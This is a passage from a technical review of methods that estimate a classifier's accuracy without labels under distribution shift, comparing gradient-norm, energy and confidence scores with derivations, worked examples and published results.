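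Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on GdScore, also moved from gradients to outputs in *MANO*. It rescales the logits of each image to add up to 1, then takes a norm with an exponent of 4 over the whole table of rescaled values. They prove that the result depends only on the average of a kind of entropy, so it measures how uncertain the classifier is across the test set. In their tests on 12 benchmarks, *MANO* did better overall than 11 competitors, including the nuclear norm.

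Deng and colleagues later tested MANO on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with three networks and got an average R² of 0.892, below the nuclear norm's 0.992. GdScore might also score lower in an independent comparison.

For methods that output an accuracy, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* gives a recent set of errors. The method it introduces, FRAP, brings in a second opinion from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. FRAP blends CLIP's predictions with the classifier's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and checks how well the classifier agrees with the blend. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* reports these MAEs, averaged over 18 test sets:

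| Method | MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| COT with a threshold | 6.72 |
| COT | 7.65 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| ProjNorm | 10.46 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| Importance weighting | 13.76 |

Importance weighting estimates accuracy from labelled data by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* explains.

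No method was best on all 18 test sets, and FRAP was best on six. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, FRAP's average error was 2.14 points, while every method without a second model was off by at least 7. On digits, FRAP's average error was 12.42 points, compared with 1.97 for the average-confidence method. Khramtsova and colleagues report errors that are mostly lower than these averages, but they used different networks and test sets, so their results don't show that the gradient method is better.

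In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) question whether a single accuracy figure is the right target, because a classifier can approach 100% accuracy by always predicting the most common class. In medicine, the share of diseased cases that a model finds often matters more than accuracy. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the confidences separately for each class and combines several confidence scores. Across 6,572 test settings, it estimates accuracy, this share and several other measures. GdScore and the entropy method combine all the classes into one number, so they can't break performance down by class.

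*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses the reliance on a model's own labels with POT, an estimator that uses the class frequencies of the training data as its reference instead of those in the model's predictions. As the predicted frequencies drifted, POT's estimates of the error rate mostly stayed within 10 percentage points of the true rate and were less sensitive to the drift than average confidence. POT assumes that the training frequencies still apply. GdScore doesn't need that assumption, but it takes its confident labels from the model and has no outside reference to correct them.

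Another option is to estimate a lower limit on accuracy instead of a best guess. *ODD* (2025) computes an upper bound on the error and evaluates it partly by coverage, the share of test sets on which the predicted accuracy does not exceed the true accuracy. Its bounds were closer to the true error than those of the earlier method it builds on, but they held slightly less often. An operator deciding whether to keep using the blurred month's traffic counts may prefer a cautious limit of 60% to a best guess of 72% that could be too high.

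## Why does a large gradient mean a familiar input in one score and high error in the other?

A large gradient indicates a familiar input in GradNorm and high error in GdScore, mainly because the two scores use different targets. A confident prediction has a large gradient with GradNorm's uniform target but a small one with the predicted class, which GdScore uses as the target for confident images. Xie and colleagues list these opposite interpretations among the differences between the two methods. The interpretations are compatible, since an input with a large norm under one method often has a small norm under the other.

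### The two norms have a nearly fixed sum

Let $c$ be the model's confidence. If the target is the predicted class, the gaps between output and target add up to $2(1-c)$, so the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is

$$N_{\text{predicted}} = 2(1-c)\sum_j |h_j|$$

With a uniform target, the gaps $p_k - 1/C$ add up to zero, so the positive ones make up half of the total size. If only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, the one positive gap is $c - 1/C$, and GradNorm is

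$$N_{\text{uniform}} = 2\Big(c-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\sum_j |h_j|$$

Adding the two gives

$$N_{\text{uniform}} + N_{\text{predicted}} = 2\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\sum_j |h_j|$$

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues state this identity, but it follows from the two definitions. For a fixed feature norm, one score rises by as much as the other falls. In the four-class example with a feature norm of 10, the two norms sum to 15. They are 13.2 and 1.8 for the confident output $(0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, and 3.0 and 12.0 for the hesitant output $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$.

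Huang and colleagues had already seen GdScore's direction in the ablation where they replaced the uniform target with the predicted class. They expected the reversal because training minimises the cross-entropy, which leaves small gradients for most ID images. Khramtsova and colleagues use the same direction in their entropy method, taking lower gradient norms as a sign that the classifier will adapt better to new data.

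The identity holds only when the other classes' probabilities are at or below $1/C$. This is always true with two classes, but with 1,000 classes the limit is 0.001, and most images probably have several classes above it. The sum is then larger than the identity gives, and the two norms can rise together. With a feature norm of 10, the output $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a GradNorm score of 9 and a predicted-class norm of 6. For $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, both are 10. The second input is therefore more familiar according to GradNorm and more likely to be misclassified according to the predicted-class norm. Both could be right, since a vehicle halfway between a car and a bus is a familiar kind of object with an uncertain label.

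### The feature norm helps one score and hurts the other

Both norms are proportional to the feature norm, but this has different consequences for each. Suppose that the hesitant input has weaker features, with a norm of 5 instead of 10:

| Input | Feature norm | Uniform target | Predicted-class target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Hesitant | 10 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Hesitant, weaker features | 5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

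With the uniform target, the confident input's gradient norm rises from 4.4 to 8.8 times the hesitant one's. With the predicted class as the target, the hesitant input's gradient norm falls from 6.7 to 3.3 times the confident one's. If the hesitant input's feature norm fell to 1.5, the two predicted-class gradient norms would be equal.

This probably explains much of the overlap Huang and colleagues saw between ID and OOD images with predicted-class targets. On their ImageNet network, ID images tend to have larger feature norms, so the two factors of the predicted-class norm partly offset each other, as they do in ExGrad.

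Their published figures allow a rough check. Without the feature norm, the predicted-class score ranks images by $1-c$, which is the same ranking as maximum softmax probability. On the SUN images, the FPR95 values in percent are as follows, where the last figure adds the reported gap of 48.35 points to GradNorm's result:

| Target | Output factor alone | Output factor × feature norm |
|---|---|---|
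| Uniform | 69.49 | 46.48 |
| Predicted class | 79.98 | 94.83 |

Multiplying by the feature norm improves the uniform-target score by 23 points but makes the predicted-class score 15 points worse, leaving it about as bad as a random ranking, which would get 95%. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the feature norm, since the output factors alone differ by only about 10 points. Huang and colleagues, however, take the failure of the predicted-class score as evidence for using all the labels.

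The same conflict can affect accuracy estimation. If blur lowers the confidence from 0.91 to 0.70 and the feature norm from 10 to 3, the predicted-class norm stays at 1.8 even though the classifier is less certain.

### Comparing both targets on the same input

*Source-Free Domain-Invariant Performance Prediction* (Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2024) uses both targets to estimate accuracy without any training data. The method first reduces the classifier's overconfidence by grouping the test images by predicted class, fitting a Gaussian to each group's logits, and recomputing the class probabilities from those Gaussians. It then computes the last-layer gradient for each image twice, once with each target. A prediction is counted as correct if the predicted-class gradient has a smaller norm than the uniform-target gradient, and as wrong otherwise. The estimated accuracy is the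 share of predictions counted as correct.

The feature norm multiplies both gradients, so it has no effect on which is smaller. If one applied the rule to ordinary softmax outputs with the L2 norm, a little algebra shows that a prediction would count as correct exactly when

$$c > \frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{C}\Big)$$

The threshold is 0.625 for four classes and just above 0.5 for 1,000. In this case, using the gradients is equivalent to applying a confidence threshold.

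With the L1 norm, the threshold is the same if only the predicted class exceeds $1/C$, but otherwise the rule is more lenient. If the probability is split evenly over $n$ classes, the uniform-target factor is $2(1-n/C)$ and the predicted-class factor is $2(1-1/n)$, so the rule counts the prediction as correct whenever $n^2 < C$. With 1,000 classes, this condition holds for an even split over 31 classes, where the confidence is about 3%.

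So any real gain over confidence has to come from the recalibration. Results in the supplement to *Source-Free Domain-Invariant Performance Prediction* support this. On six datasets with natural shifts, the full method had an average error of 5.17 percentage points, compared with 19.76 for average confidence and 19.92 for a gradient method that works on one image at a time, apparently without the recalibration.

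The paper also gets the direction backwards in two places. It says that Huang and colleagues found larger gradient norms for OOD images, but they found smaller ones. Its printed formula for accuracy counts the images with smaller uniform-target gradients, which the text treats as misclassified. Implementing the formula as printed would therefore give the estimated error rate instead of the accuracy.

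### Averaging before or after taking the norm

GradNorm takes the norm of each input's gradient, whereas GdScore averages the gradients over the whole test set and then takes the norm of that average. The results can be very different. Suppose two images have the same feature vector, with an L1 norm of 10, and the outputs $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. (In a real network identical features would give identical outputs, but nearly identical features could come close to this example.) With predicted-class targets, the gaps between output and target are $(-0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, -0.4)$. Each gradient has an L1 norm of 8, so the average of the norms is 8, but the gradients cancel, so the norm of their average is zero. With a uniform target, each gradient has a norm of 2, and the average gradient is again zero.

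How much cancels depends on the images' features. If the two images had feature vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, nothing would cancel, and the averaged gradient would have four entries of size 2 and a norm of 8. Real test sets fall between these extremes because images of different classes share some features.

Training produces this kind of cancellation. Apart from regularisation, which penalises large weights, training pushes the average gradient over the labelled training set towards zero. Individual training images can still have large gradients, provided they cancel out. An averaged gradient therefore measures a mismatch shared by many images, while a norm taken for each image also picks up errors that would cancel out across the set.

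Averaging also changes what a uniform target measures. Suppose the classifier is fully confident about every image and predicts all classes equally often. The row of the averaged gradient for class $k$ is then

$$\frac{1}{C}(\mu_k - \mu)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the images predicted as class $k$, and $\mu$ is the average over all images. The norm of this gradient measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space, which is close to what the dispersion score measures. Averaging the GradNorm scores of the individual images would give $2(1-1/C)$ times their average feature norm instead, and the distances between classes would have no effect. "GradNorm on a test set" can therefore mean either of two quite different scores.

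The same issue arises for the $C$ possible labels of one image. Igoe and colleagues also tested a version of GradNorm that takes the norm for each label first and then averages the norms with equal weights. As in ExGrad, the last-layer norm for label $k$ is $2(1-p_k)$ times the feature norm. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the average over labels is

$$2\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\sum_j |h_j|$$

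The softmax output drops out, leaving only the feature norm. In their tests on six pairs of small datasets, this score had an average AUROC of 85.0%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. The expression is also the right-hand side of the identity above, so when only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, cancellation between labels reduces GradNorm by exactly the predicted-class norm.

The order of averaging and taking the norm matters in code because a large test set usually has to go through the network in batches. The published GdScore algorithm uses a single gradient over the whole set. A program that takes the norm for each batch and then averages the norms computes a different score that changes with the batch size. For the two images with equal features, the score is 8 with batches of one and 0 with a batch of two.

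Libraries for OOD detection have to keep each input's gradient separate. The GradNorm code in the detectors library processes inputs one at a time and resets the stored gradient before each one. Without the reset, each score would include the gradients of all earlier inputs, because PyTorch adds every new gradient to the stored one. With newer versions of PyTorch, the pytorch-ood library processes a whole batch together but still computes a separate gradient for each input.

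The supplement to the 2024 paper by Khramtsova and colleagues compares gradient scores for single images with the whole-set score of Xie and colleagues. The average error was 19.92 points for the single-image scores. For the whole-set score, it was 12.16 points with 1% of the labelled source data and 10.12 with 5%, but that score used the labelled data to fit a regression from score to accuracy. The same regression step reduced the error of average confidence, which involves no gradient, from 19.76 points to 13.57 with 1% of the data and 10.78 with 5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the regression, and the comparison can't show which order of averaging is better.

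### GradNorm's gradient inside GdScore

GdScore assigns random labels to images with a confidence of 0.5 or less. Each class has a chance of $1/C$ of becoming the label, so the expected gradient for such an image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_k-t_k)h_j\big] = \Big(p_k-\frac{1}{C}\Big)h_j$$

This is the gradient GradNorm uses for the same image. For uncertain images, the two methods' gradients are equal in expectation, although Xie and colleagues present the choice of loss as a difference between the methods.

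Random labels and a uniform target give closely matching gradients only if there are many uncertain images. With ten classes and 10,000 random labels, each class's share of the labels typically differs from 10% by about 0.3 percentage points. With 500 labels, it differs by about 1.3 points, so drawing the labels again could noticeably change the score. Using the uniform target for the uncertain images would remove this randomness without changing the expected gradient.

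The connection undermines the claim that more errors always mean a larger score. A single image with a random label has a large gradient when the classifier is uncertain about it. But over many such images, most of the random labels' effects cancel, leaving the distance of the predictions from uniform, which shrinks as the classifier becomes less certain.

Suppose every image in a large four-class test set has the same features, with a norm of 10, and the same output, with the probability not given to the predicted class split evenly among the other three. With the L1 norm, the score is 9.8 at a confidence of 0.51, just above the threshold, and about 4.8 at 0.49, just below it. The score falls to 3.0 at a confidence of 0.4 and to zero when the output is uniform.

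Mixing images the classifier is confident about with images it is uncertain about causes another problem, because their gradients point in opposite directions. A training step on a confidently classified image, with the predicted class as its label, would raise the classifier's confidence in that class, while an average step on an uncertain one, with random labels, would lower it. The next table shows this for a test set that mixes the two outputs from the four-class example, again with the same features and predicted class for every image. The accuracies assume that confidence matches accuracy.

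| Share of uncertain images | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 81% | 0.8 |
| 37.5% | 72% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 40% | 3.0 |

As accuracy falls from 91% to 72%, the score falls too, when GdScore should rise. Test sets with accuracies of 81% and about 63% would get the same score. The exponent of 0.3 that GdScore uses would multiply every score in this example by the same factor, so it wouldn't change the pattern. Adding more classes with the same mix of images wouldn't change it either, as long as each class had its own features.

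GdScore nevertheless followed accuracy closely on corrupted images, and overconfidence may be part of the reason. If the confident images had a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.91, the score would reach zero when only 6% of the images were uncertain, and would rise as that share grew. Above 6%, if accuracy within each group stayed the same, the score and the overall accuracy would both change in proportion to the share of uncertain images, so plotting one against the other would give a straight line.

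## Can an out-of-distribution score be reused to predict error on a shifted test set?

Some OOD scores can be reused to predict error, and GradNorm is probably one of them. The direct evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared GradNorm with GdScore as accuracy scores on seven benchmarks. GdScore did better on all seven, and they took this to suggest that OOD detection and accuracy estimation can't be done with the same methods. But GradNorm did better than most of the methods designed to estimate accuracy in their main results table, which is evidence against that conclusion.

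### GradNorm as an accuracy score

The comparison used only ResNet18. The table gives the R² values alongside the ResNet18 results for ATC and for the best of the eight rival estimators in the paper's main comparison. The last column shows how many of those eight GradNorm beats.

| Benchmark | Kind of shift | GradNorm | GdScore | ATC | Best of the eight rivals | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
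| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.884 | Dispersion, 0.968 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruption | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.938 | ProjNorm, 0.979 | 7 |
| TinyImageNet | Corruption | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.751 | ProjNorm, 0.970 | 6 |
| Office-31 | Natural | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.843 | ATC, 0.843 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Natural | 0.848 | 0.876 | 0.571 | Rotation, 0.822 | 8 |
| Entity-30 | New subgroups | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.611 | Rotation, 0.964 | 7 (one tie) |
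| Living-17 | New subgroups | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.940 | ATC, 0.940 | 8 |

(The rotation method trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned, and uses its error on that task as a stand-in for its error on the real one.)

GradNorm outperforms the eight rival methods in 48 of 56 comparisons. Its average R² over the seven benchmarks is 0.882, compared with 0.914 for GdScore and 0.840 for the rotation method, the best of the eight. If Xie and colleagues had included GradNorm in their main table, it would have ranked second of ten on these benchmarks.

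GdScore's lead is probably real, since it is unlikely to have won all seven comparisons by luck. But finishing second doesn't make GradNorm unsuitable for predicting error on a shifted test set, since ATC was designed for that task and also lost to GdScore.

One of the eight competing methods, average confidence, is also an OOD score reused to predict error. GradNorm beats it on all seven benchmarks, by 0.394 on Entity-30 and 0.029 on Living-17.

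A score can predict accuracy without being a good detector. In the OpenOOD benchmark, GradNorm barely beat chance at detecting new classes with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In another study with the same architecture and training set, it had an R² of 0.951 for accuracy under corruption. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How much the comparison can support

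The comparison somewhat favours GdScore because Xie and colleagues studied its confidence threshold and norm on some of the same benchmarks, also with ResNet18, whereas Huang and colleagues designed GradNorm for a different task.

Some of the gaps are also very small. GradNorm's R² is lower than GdScore's by 0.005 on CIFAR-100, 0.006 on Entity-30 and 0.007 on Living-17. GdScore's R² on CIFAR-100 is 0.983 in this comparison and 0.987 in the main table, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two methods on that dataset.

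The natural shifts have too few test sets to rank the methods. With the six points from Office-31, an R² of 0.596 gives a standard 95% interval for the true correlation of about −0.1 to 0.97. GdScore's interval is nearly the same, and ATC's win on this benchmark is just as uncertain. The six points also come from three networks. If one network has larger features than another, its GradNorm scores will be higher at the same accuracy, which lowers R² even if the score works well within each network.

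The paper doesn't describe how GradNorm was averaged over a test set. Averaging before taking the norm gives a different score from averaging afterward, and the exponent may also differ from GdScore's. Under corruption, GdScore works about as well with uniform targets as with true labels, so GradNorm's large deficit on TinyImageNet (0.894 against 0.971) probably comes from the exponent or the averaging rather than the target. If so, some of that deficit could be easy to remove.

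R² also doesn't show the direction of the relationship, because it is the same for a score and its negative. GradNorm should fall as accuracy falls, since blur tends to weaken the features and flatten the outputs, but the published figures would be the same if it rose. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a higher score should mean higher accuracy, but on the paintings in PACS, one estimator had an R² of 0.881 and a Spearman correlation of −0.911, so it ranked the models in nearly the reverse order. An operator who fits a line for one network will learn the direction, but the estimate will still be wrong if the direction changes between the artificial shifts and the real one.

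Two large recent comparisons, one by Yu and colleagues and the other in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, omit GradNorm, so they don't help confirm the result. Xie and colleagues don't convert GradNorm into an estimated accuracy, but researchers testing other OOD scores have done this with those scores.

### From an OOD score to an error rate

Techapanurak and Okatani describe a procedure that works with any OOD score:

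1. Take labelled images that were not used to train the classifier, and make shifted copies of them, for example with several kinds of blur and noise at several strengths.
2. For each shifted copy of the set, compute the average OOD score and the true error rate.
3. Fit a function that predicts the error rate from the average score.
4. Compute the average score on the new, unlabelled images, and use the function to convert it into an estimated error rate.
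5. Raise an alert if the estimate exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

Suppose the roadside camera's operator uses the energy score. Three artificially degraded sets have average energies of −12, −10 and −8 and error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. The line through these points is error = 65 + 5 × energy. If the images taken after a month of grime have an average energy of −9, the estimated error rate is 20%.

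Techapanurak and Okatani fitted a small two-layer neural network instead of a line. They took the regression approach from Elsahar and Gallé, who used it for language tasks in 2019. According to Techapanurak and Okatani, a domain classifier performed best in that earlier work. This classifier learns to tell the original data from the new data, and its accuracy on held-out examples measures how different the two are. If it does no better than guessing, the data have probably not changed much.

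### Eight scores put to the test

Techapanurak and Okatani compared the domain classifier with seven OOD scores, all on ResNet-50 networks. Three are forms of confidence: ordinary confidence, confidence rescaled to match accuracy better, and MC dropout, which averages confidence over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. ODIN also uses confidence, but first changes the image slightly to raise it. The cosine score replaces the network's last layer with one that compares the feature vector with each class's weights by direction only. The two Mahalanobis scores combine distances from several layers, one by adding them and the other with weights learned from adversarial images.

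For the corruption tests, they used ImageNet and a set of food photographs in 46 classes. They fitted the regression on six types of corruption and tested it on the other 13, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 65 test sets. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the corruption types. For Office-31, they trained the classifier on product photographs from Amazon, fitted the regression on corrupted copies of those photographs, and tested it on photographs from two cameras. The table gives the MAE of the predicted error rate in percentage points. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet.

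| Score | Food, from scratch | Food, pretrained | ImageNet | Office-31, from scratch | Office-31, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| Rescaled confidence | 15.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| MC dropout | 15.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Cosine | 6.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| ODIN | 14.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| Mahalanobis, added up | 15.3 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
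| Mahalanobis, learned weights | 14.3 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 8.2 |
| Domain classifier | 16.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 16.8 |

On ImageNet, estimates from the cosine score are off by 3.8 points on average, which could be good enough to decide whether to keep using a classifier, while estimates from the Mahalanobis distance are off by about 15. The cosine score, MC dropout and the two plain confidence scores differ little compared with the variation between splits of the corruption types, so their order on ImageNet means little.

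The Office-31 results are noisier because each test set has only 50 photographs. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in general, its accuracy on 50 random photographs will differ from 80% by about 4.5 points on average, just by chance, so an MAE of 5.6 is close to the best anyone could expect.

The Mahalanobis distance predicts error most accurately on Office-31 with a pretrained network, but Techapanurak and Okatani think this is a coincidence. When they plotted the score against the error rate for the corrupted Amazon photographs, the points were widely scattered, so the fitted function could easily have predicted poorly. All 18 test sets also come from two cameras, so the experiment is closer to a test on two shifts than on 18.

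### Detecting change and detecting damage

The Mahalanobis distance and the domain classifier both fail because they respond to changes in the images whether or not those changes cause errors. Techapanurak and Okatani point out that the Mahalanobis distance can mark an image as an anomaly even though the network classifies it correctly. In addition, once the domain classifier can tell all the new images from the old ones, its score can't rise any further, although the error rate might be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

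Many shifts do not increase a network's error. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, compares errors on ordinary and shifted data in 264 settings, and the error rose in only 153. In the other 111, even a perfect shift detector would have wrongly signalled a rise in error.

Detection results can still help in choosing a score to predict error if the detection task is hard enough. Techapanurak and Okatani also tested how well the seven OOD scores detect foods from classes missing from the training set. With a pretrained network, the scores that detected these foods better mostly predicted error better too (Spearman correlation 0.89). Both Mahalanobis versions were poor at both tasks. An easier test was to tell photographs of food from photographs of dogs, plants, birds and cars. Nearly every score did well on it after pretraining, so an engineer who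 used that test to choose a score could have picked Mahalanobis.

Two scores with similar detection results can also differ widely in how well they estimate accuracy. For the food network trained from scratch, confidence had an AUROC of 82.5% for new classes and the cosine score had 83.7%, but their errors as accuracy estimators were 15.8 and 6.6 points. Squaring positive scores preserves their ranking, so AUROC stays the same, but it changes their average. A score can be reused to predict error only if the same average corresponds to roughly the same error rate under different kinds of shift, which detection doesn't require.

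### Why the cosine score may transfer better

One way for this to fail is through the size of the features. Suppose fog halves every feature of every photograph. If the last layer has no added constants, every logit halves too, so the largest logit stays the largest and the classifier makes exactly the same predictions. Its accuracy doesn't change, but most of the scores do. For the roadside photograph with features $(2, 1)$ and logits of 2, 1 and 0, they change as follows:

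| Quantity | Before | After halving the features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Car | Car |
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Energy | −2.41 | −1.68 |
| GradNorm | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| Cosine between features and class weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A function fitted on other corruptions would wrongly predict a loss of accuracy from these changes. The cosine score avoids this error because it does not depend on length. This could explain its large advantage on the food network trained from scratch, although Techapanurak and Okatani did not test the explanation. A practical drawback of the cosine score is that the network must be trained with a different last layer.

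GradNorm has the largest relative change in the table because it multiplies two quantities that both shrink, so in principle it is more exposed to this problem than confidence is. Yet it followed accuracy more closely than confidence did on all seven of Xie and colleagues' benchmarks, presumably because smaller features tended to accompany real errors there. R² within a benchmark doesn't show whether a line fitted to GradNorm on one kind of corruption would hold for another.

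*CURE-OOD* (2026) tested classification-style OOD scores on models that predict patients' survival over time. These models can break the assumption that larger logits mean greater confidence, and in some settings ID inputs scored as more out-of-distribution than OOD inputs. The average of such a score could move in the wrong direction as the data got worse.

### Average energy

Peng, Zou and colleagues got the strongest results for a reused OOD score in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024). They observed that accuracy falls and average energy rises as fog on CIFAR-10 photographs gets thicker. So they averaged the energy score over each test set and fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from that average.

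On corrupted images, average energy had a mean R² of 0.957 for CIFAR-10, 0.963 for CIFAR-100 and 0.964 for TinyImageNet. The next table gives the MAE, in percentage points, when the fitted line is applied to natural shifts, which is closer to what an operator would do. MNLI is a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Natural shifts of | Average energy | Nuclear norm | Fréchet distance | ATC | Average confidence |
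|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 3.42 | 8.47 | 8.15 | 8.61 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.23 | 3.84 | 11.05 | 11.37 | 10.90 |
| MNLI | 7.23 | 8.44 | 16.98 | 15.77 | 16.08 |

A plain average of an OOD score did better here than several methods designed for accuracy estimation. The most informative comparison is with the nuclear norm and the Fréchet distance because, like the OOD score, they aren't percentages and need a fitted line. Average confidence and ATC can be read directly as accuracies, as Peng and colleagues describe them, so these two methods may have done worse partly because no line was fitted to them.

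The averages include some test sets on which the energy estimate was much less accurate. On STL-10, a set of photographs with mostly the same classes as CIFAR-10, it was off by 5.86 points, compared with about 1.5 on two re-collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. For MNLI, it was off by 10.48 points on sentences that people had written to fool language models.

Anyone who implements these methods should check the formulas, because two of them are reversed. Techapanurak and Okatani's formula for the error rate counts correct predictions, and Peng and colleagues' formula for accuracy counts wrong ones. Peng and colleagues also say in one place that correctly classified inputs have low energy and in another that they have high energy. Only the first statement matches their experiments.

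### A score that discards the average

Peng and colleagues present average energy mainly as a step towards their own score, meta-distribution energy (MDE). MDE applies a softmax across all the images in the test set, using their energies $E_i$, and averages the negative logarithms of the results. Writing this out for $N$ images gives

$$\text{MDE} = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(E_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i$$

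The MDE paper describes MDE as a smoother version of average energy, but for test sets of equal size, MDE depends only on how spread out the energies are. If every energy rises by 2, both terms in MDE rise by 2 and MDE stays the same. For example, a set with energies of −10, −10, −10 and −4 has the same MDE as one with −8, −8, −8 and −2, although their averages are −8.5 and −6.5. MDE did better than average energy on the natural shifts, with MAEs of 1.78, 2.15 and 5.76 points, so the spread seems to contain useful information. But these results are not evidence that an OOD score can be reused by averaging it.

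This also affects how to read the later benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which includes MDE but not average energy. They tested whether each estimator could rank different models by accuracy on a fixed test set. MDE's rank correlation with accuracy was negative on 23 of their 29 datasets. Peng and colleagues' theory would predict a negative correlation, since it links a higher MDE to a higher loss, but Yu and colleagues count it as a failure because they require higher scores to mean higher accuracy. After flipping the sign, MDE's average correlation is 0.34, compared with 0.68 for ATC. On three datasets the original correlation was clearly positive (0.32 to 0.54), so no single choice of sign works everywhere.

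Ranking models by accuracy is harder with energy-based scores than tracking one model's accuracy across test sets. Doubling a network's logits changes its energies but not its accuracy, and networks differ in the size of their logits for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The regression procedure avoids this problem by fitting a separate function for each network.

### OOD scores alongside other estimates

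In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the energy score on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how well they match what people want. They translated English prompts, responses or both into other languages, then measured how often the reward model still scored the better of two responses higher and how well the energy score detected the translated text.

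| Translated text | Accuracy (%) | Detection AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | – |
| Prompts | 70.3 | 63.1 |
| Responses | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Both | 64.4 | 77.1 |

The shifts that are easier to detect also increase error more, as we would expect if the energy score can be reused to predict error. But the comparison covers only three shifts, and LeVine and colleagues didn't use the energy score to estimate accuracy.

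A detector can also correct another estimator instead of replacing it. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, adds a check on distance from the expected data to existing accuracy estimators. This gave the best available results on 10 of 13 tasks. On all the datasets, the check significantly improved estimators based on agreement between models.

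*ODD* similarly uses a domain classifier to measure how much the new data overlap with the original data, as one step in calculating its upper bound on the error.

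## When does an out-of-distribution score stop tracking accuracy?

An OOD score depends only on the images and the classifier, so it can't reflect a change in the correct labels alone. Suppose the roadside classifier has two classes, car and bus, and 10 of every 100 photographs show a minibus, which it always labels a car. While minibuses count as cars, it gets 95 of the 100 right. If the traffic authority then decides that minibuses are buses, the classifier gets only 85 of the same photographs right. GradNorm, energy and average confidence keep their old values, and so does GdScore if the program draws the same random labels. If the authority had instead swapped the names of the two classes, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to 5%, again with no change in any score.

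The impossibility theorem of Garg and colleagues generalises this example. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the test data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(Y=f(x)\mid X=x)\big]$$

Suppose that two different versions of $P(Y \mid X)$ both fit everything the operator knows, and that a classifier predicts a class more likely under the first version for every input where the two differ. This classifier is more accurate under the first version, but any estimation method gets the same data in both cases, so its estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

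The operator can compute the accuracy again if they can assume either covariate shift or label shift, the two explanations considered earlier for a month with more boxy vehicles. Under covariate shift, they reweight the labelled examples by how much more common each kind of input has become. This works only if every kind of test input also occurs in the labelled data, so it fails if no labelled photograph shows similar grime. Under label shift, they reweight the examples by how much more common each class has become.

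To see how much the two answers can differ, suppose every vehicle looks either boxy or low, and the classifier calls boxy vehicles buses and low ones cars. In the labelled data, half of the vehicles are buses, and 90% of buses and 30% of cars look boxy. The classifier is then 80% accurate, and 60% of the photographs show boxy vehicles. In the new month, the share of boxy vehicles rises to 84%.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Accuracy in the new month |
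|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% of boxy vehicles are buses, 87.5% of low ones are cars | 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77% |
| Label shift | 90% of buses and 30% of cars look boxy, so buses are now 90% of traffic | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% |

Accuracy has fallen in one case and risen in the other, although the photographs, and therefore all the scores, are identical.

### A partial check without labels

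The theorem covers methods that must work for every possible classifier. Neural networks are a narrower family, and Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern in them that gives some warning of trouble. On many shifts, a network's accuracy on the shifted data rises linearly with its accuracy on the original data, once both are on a suitable scale. In these cases, agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same label, follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

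On six of the eight shifts in the main comparison, the linear relations for accuracy and agreement both had an R² of at least 0.97. Where this pattern held, the predicted error was off by at most about 2 percentage points on average. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A weak linear fit for agreement therefore suggests that the estimates are unreliable.

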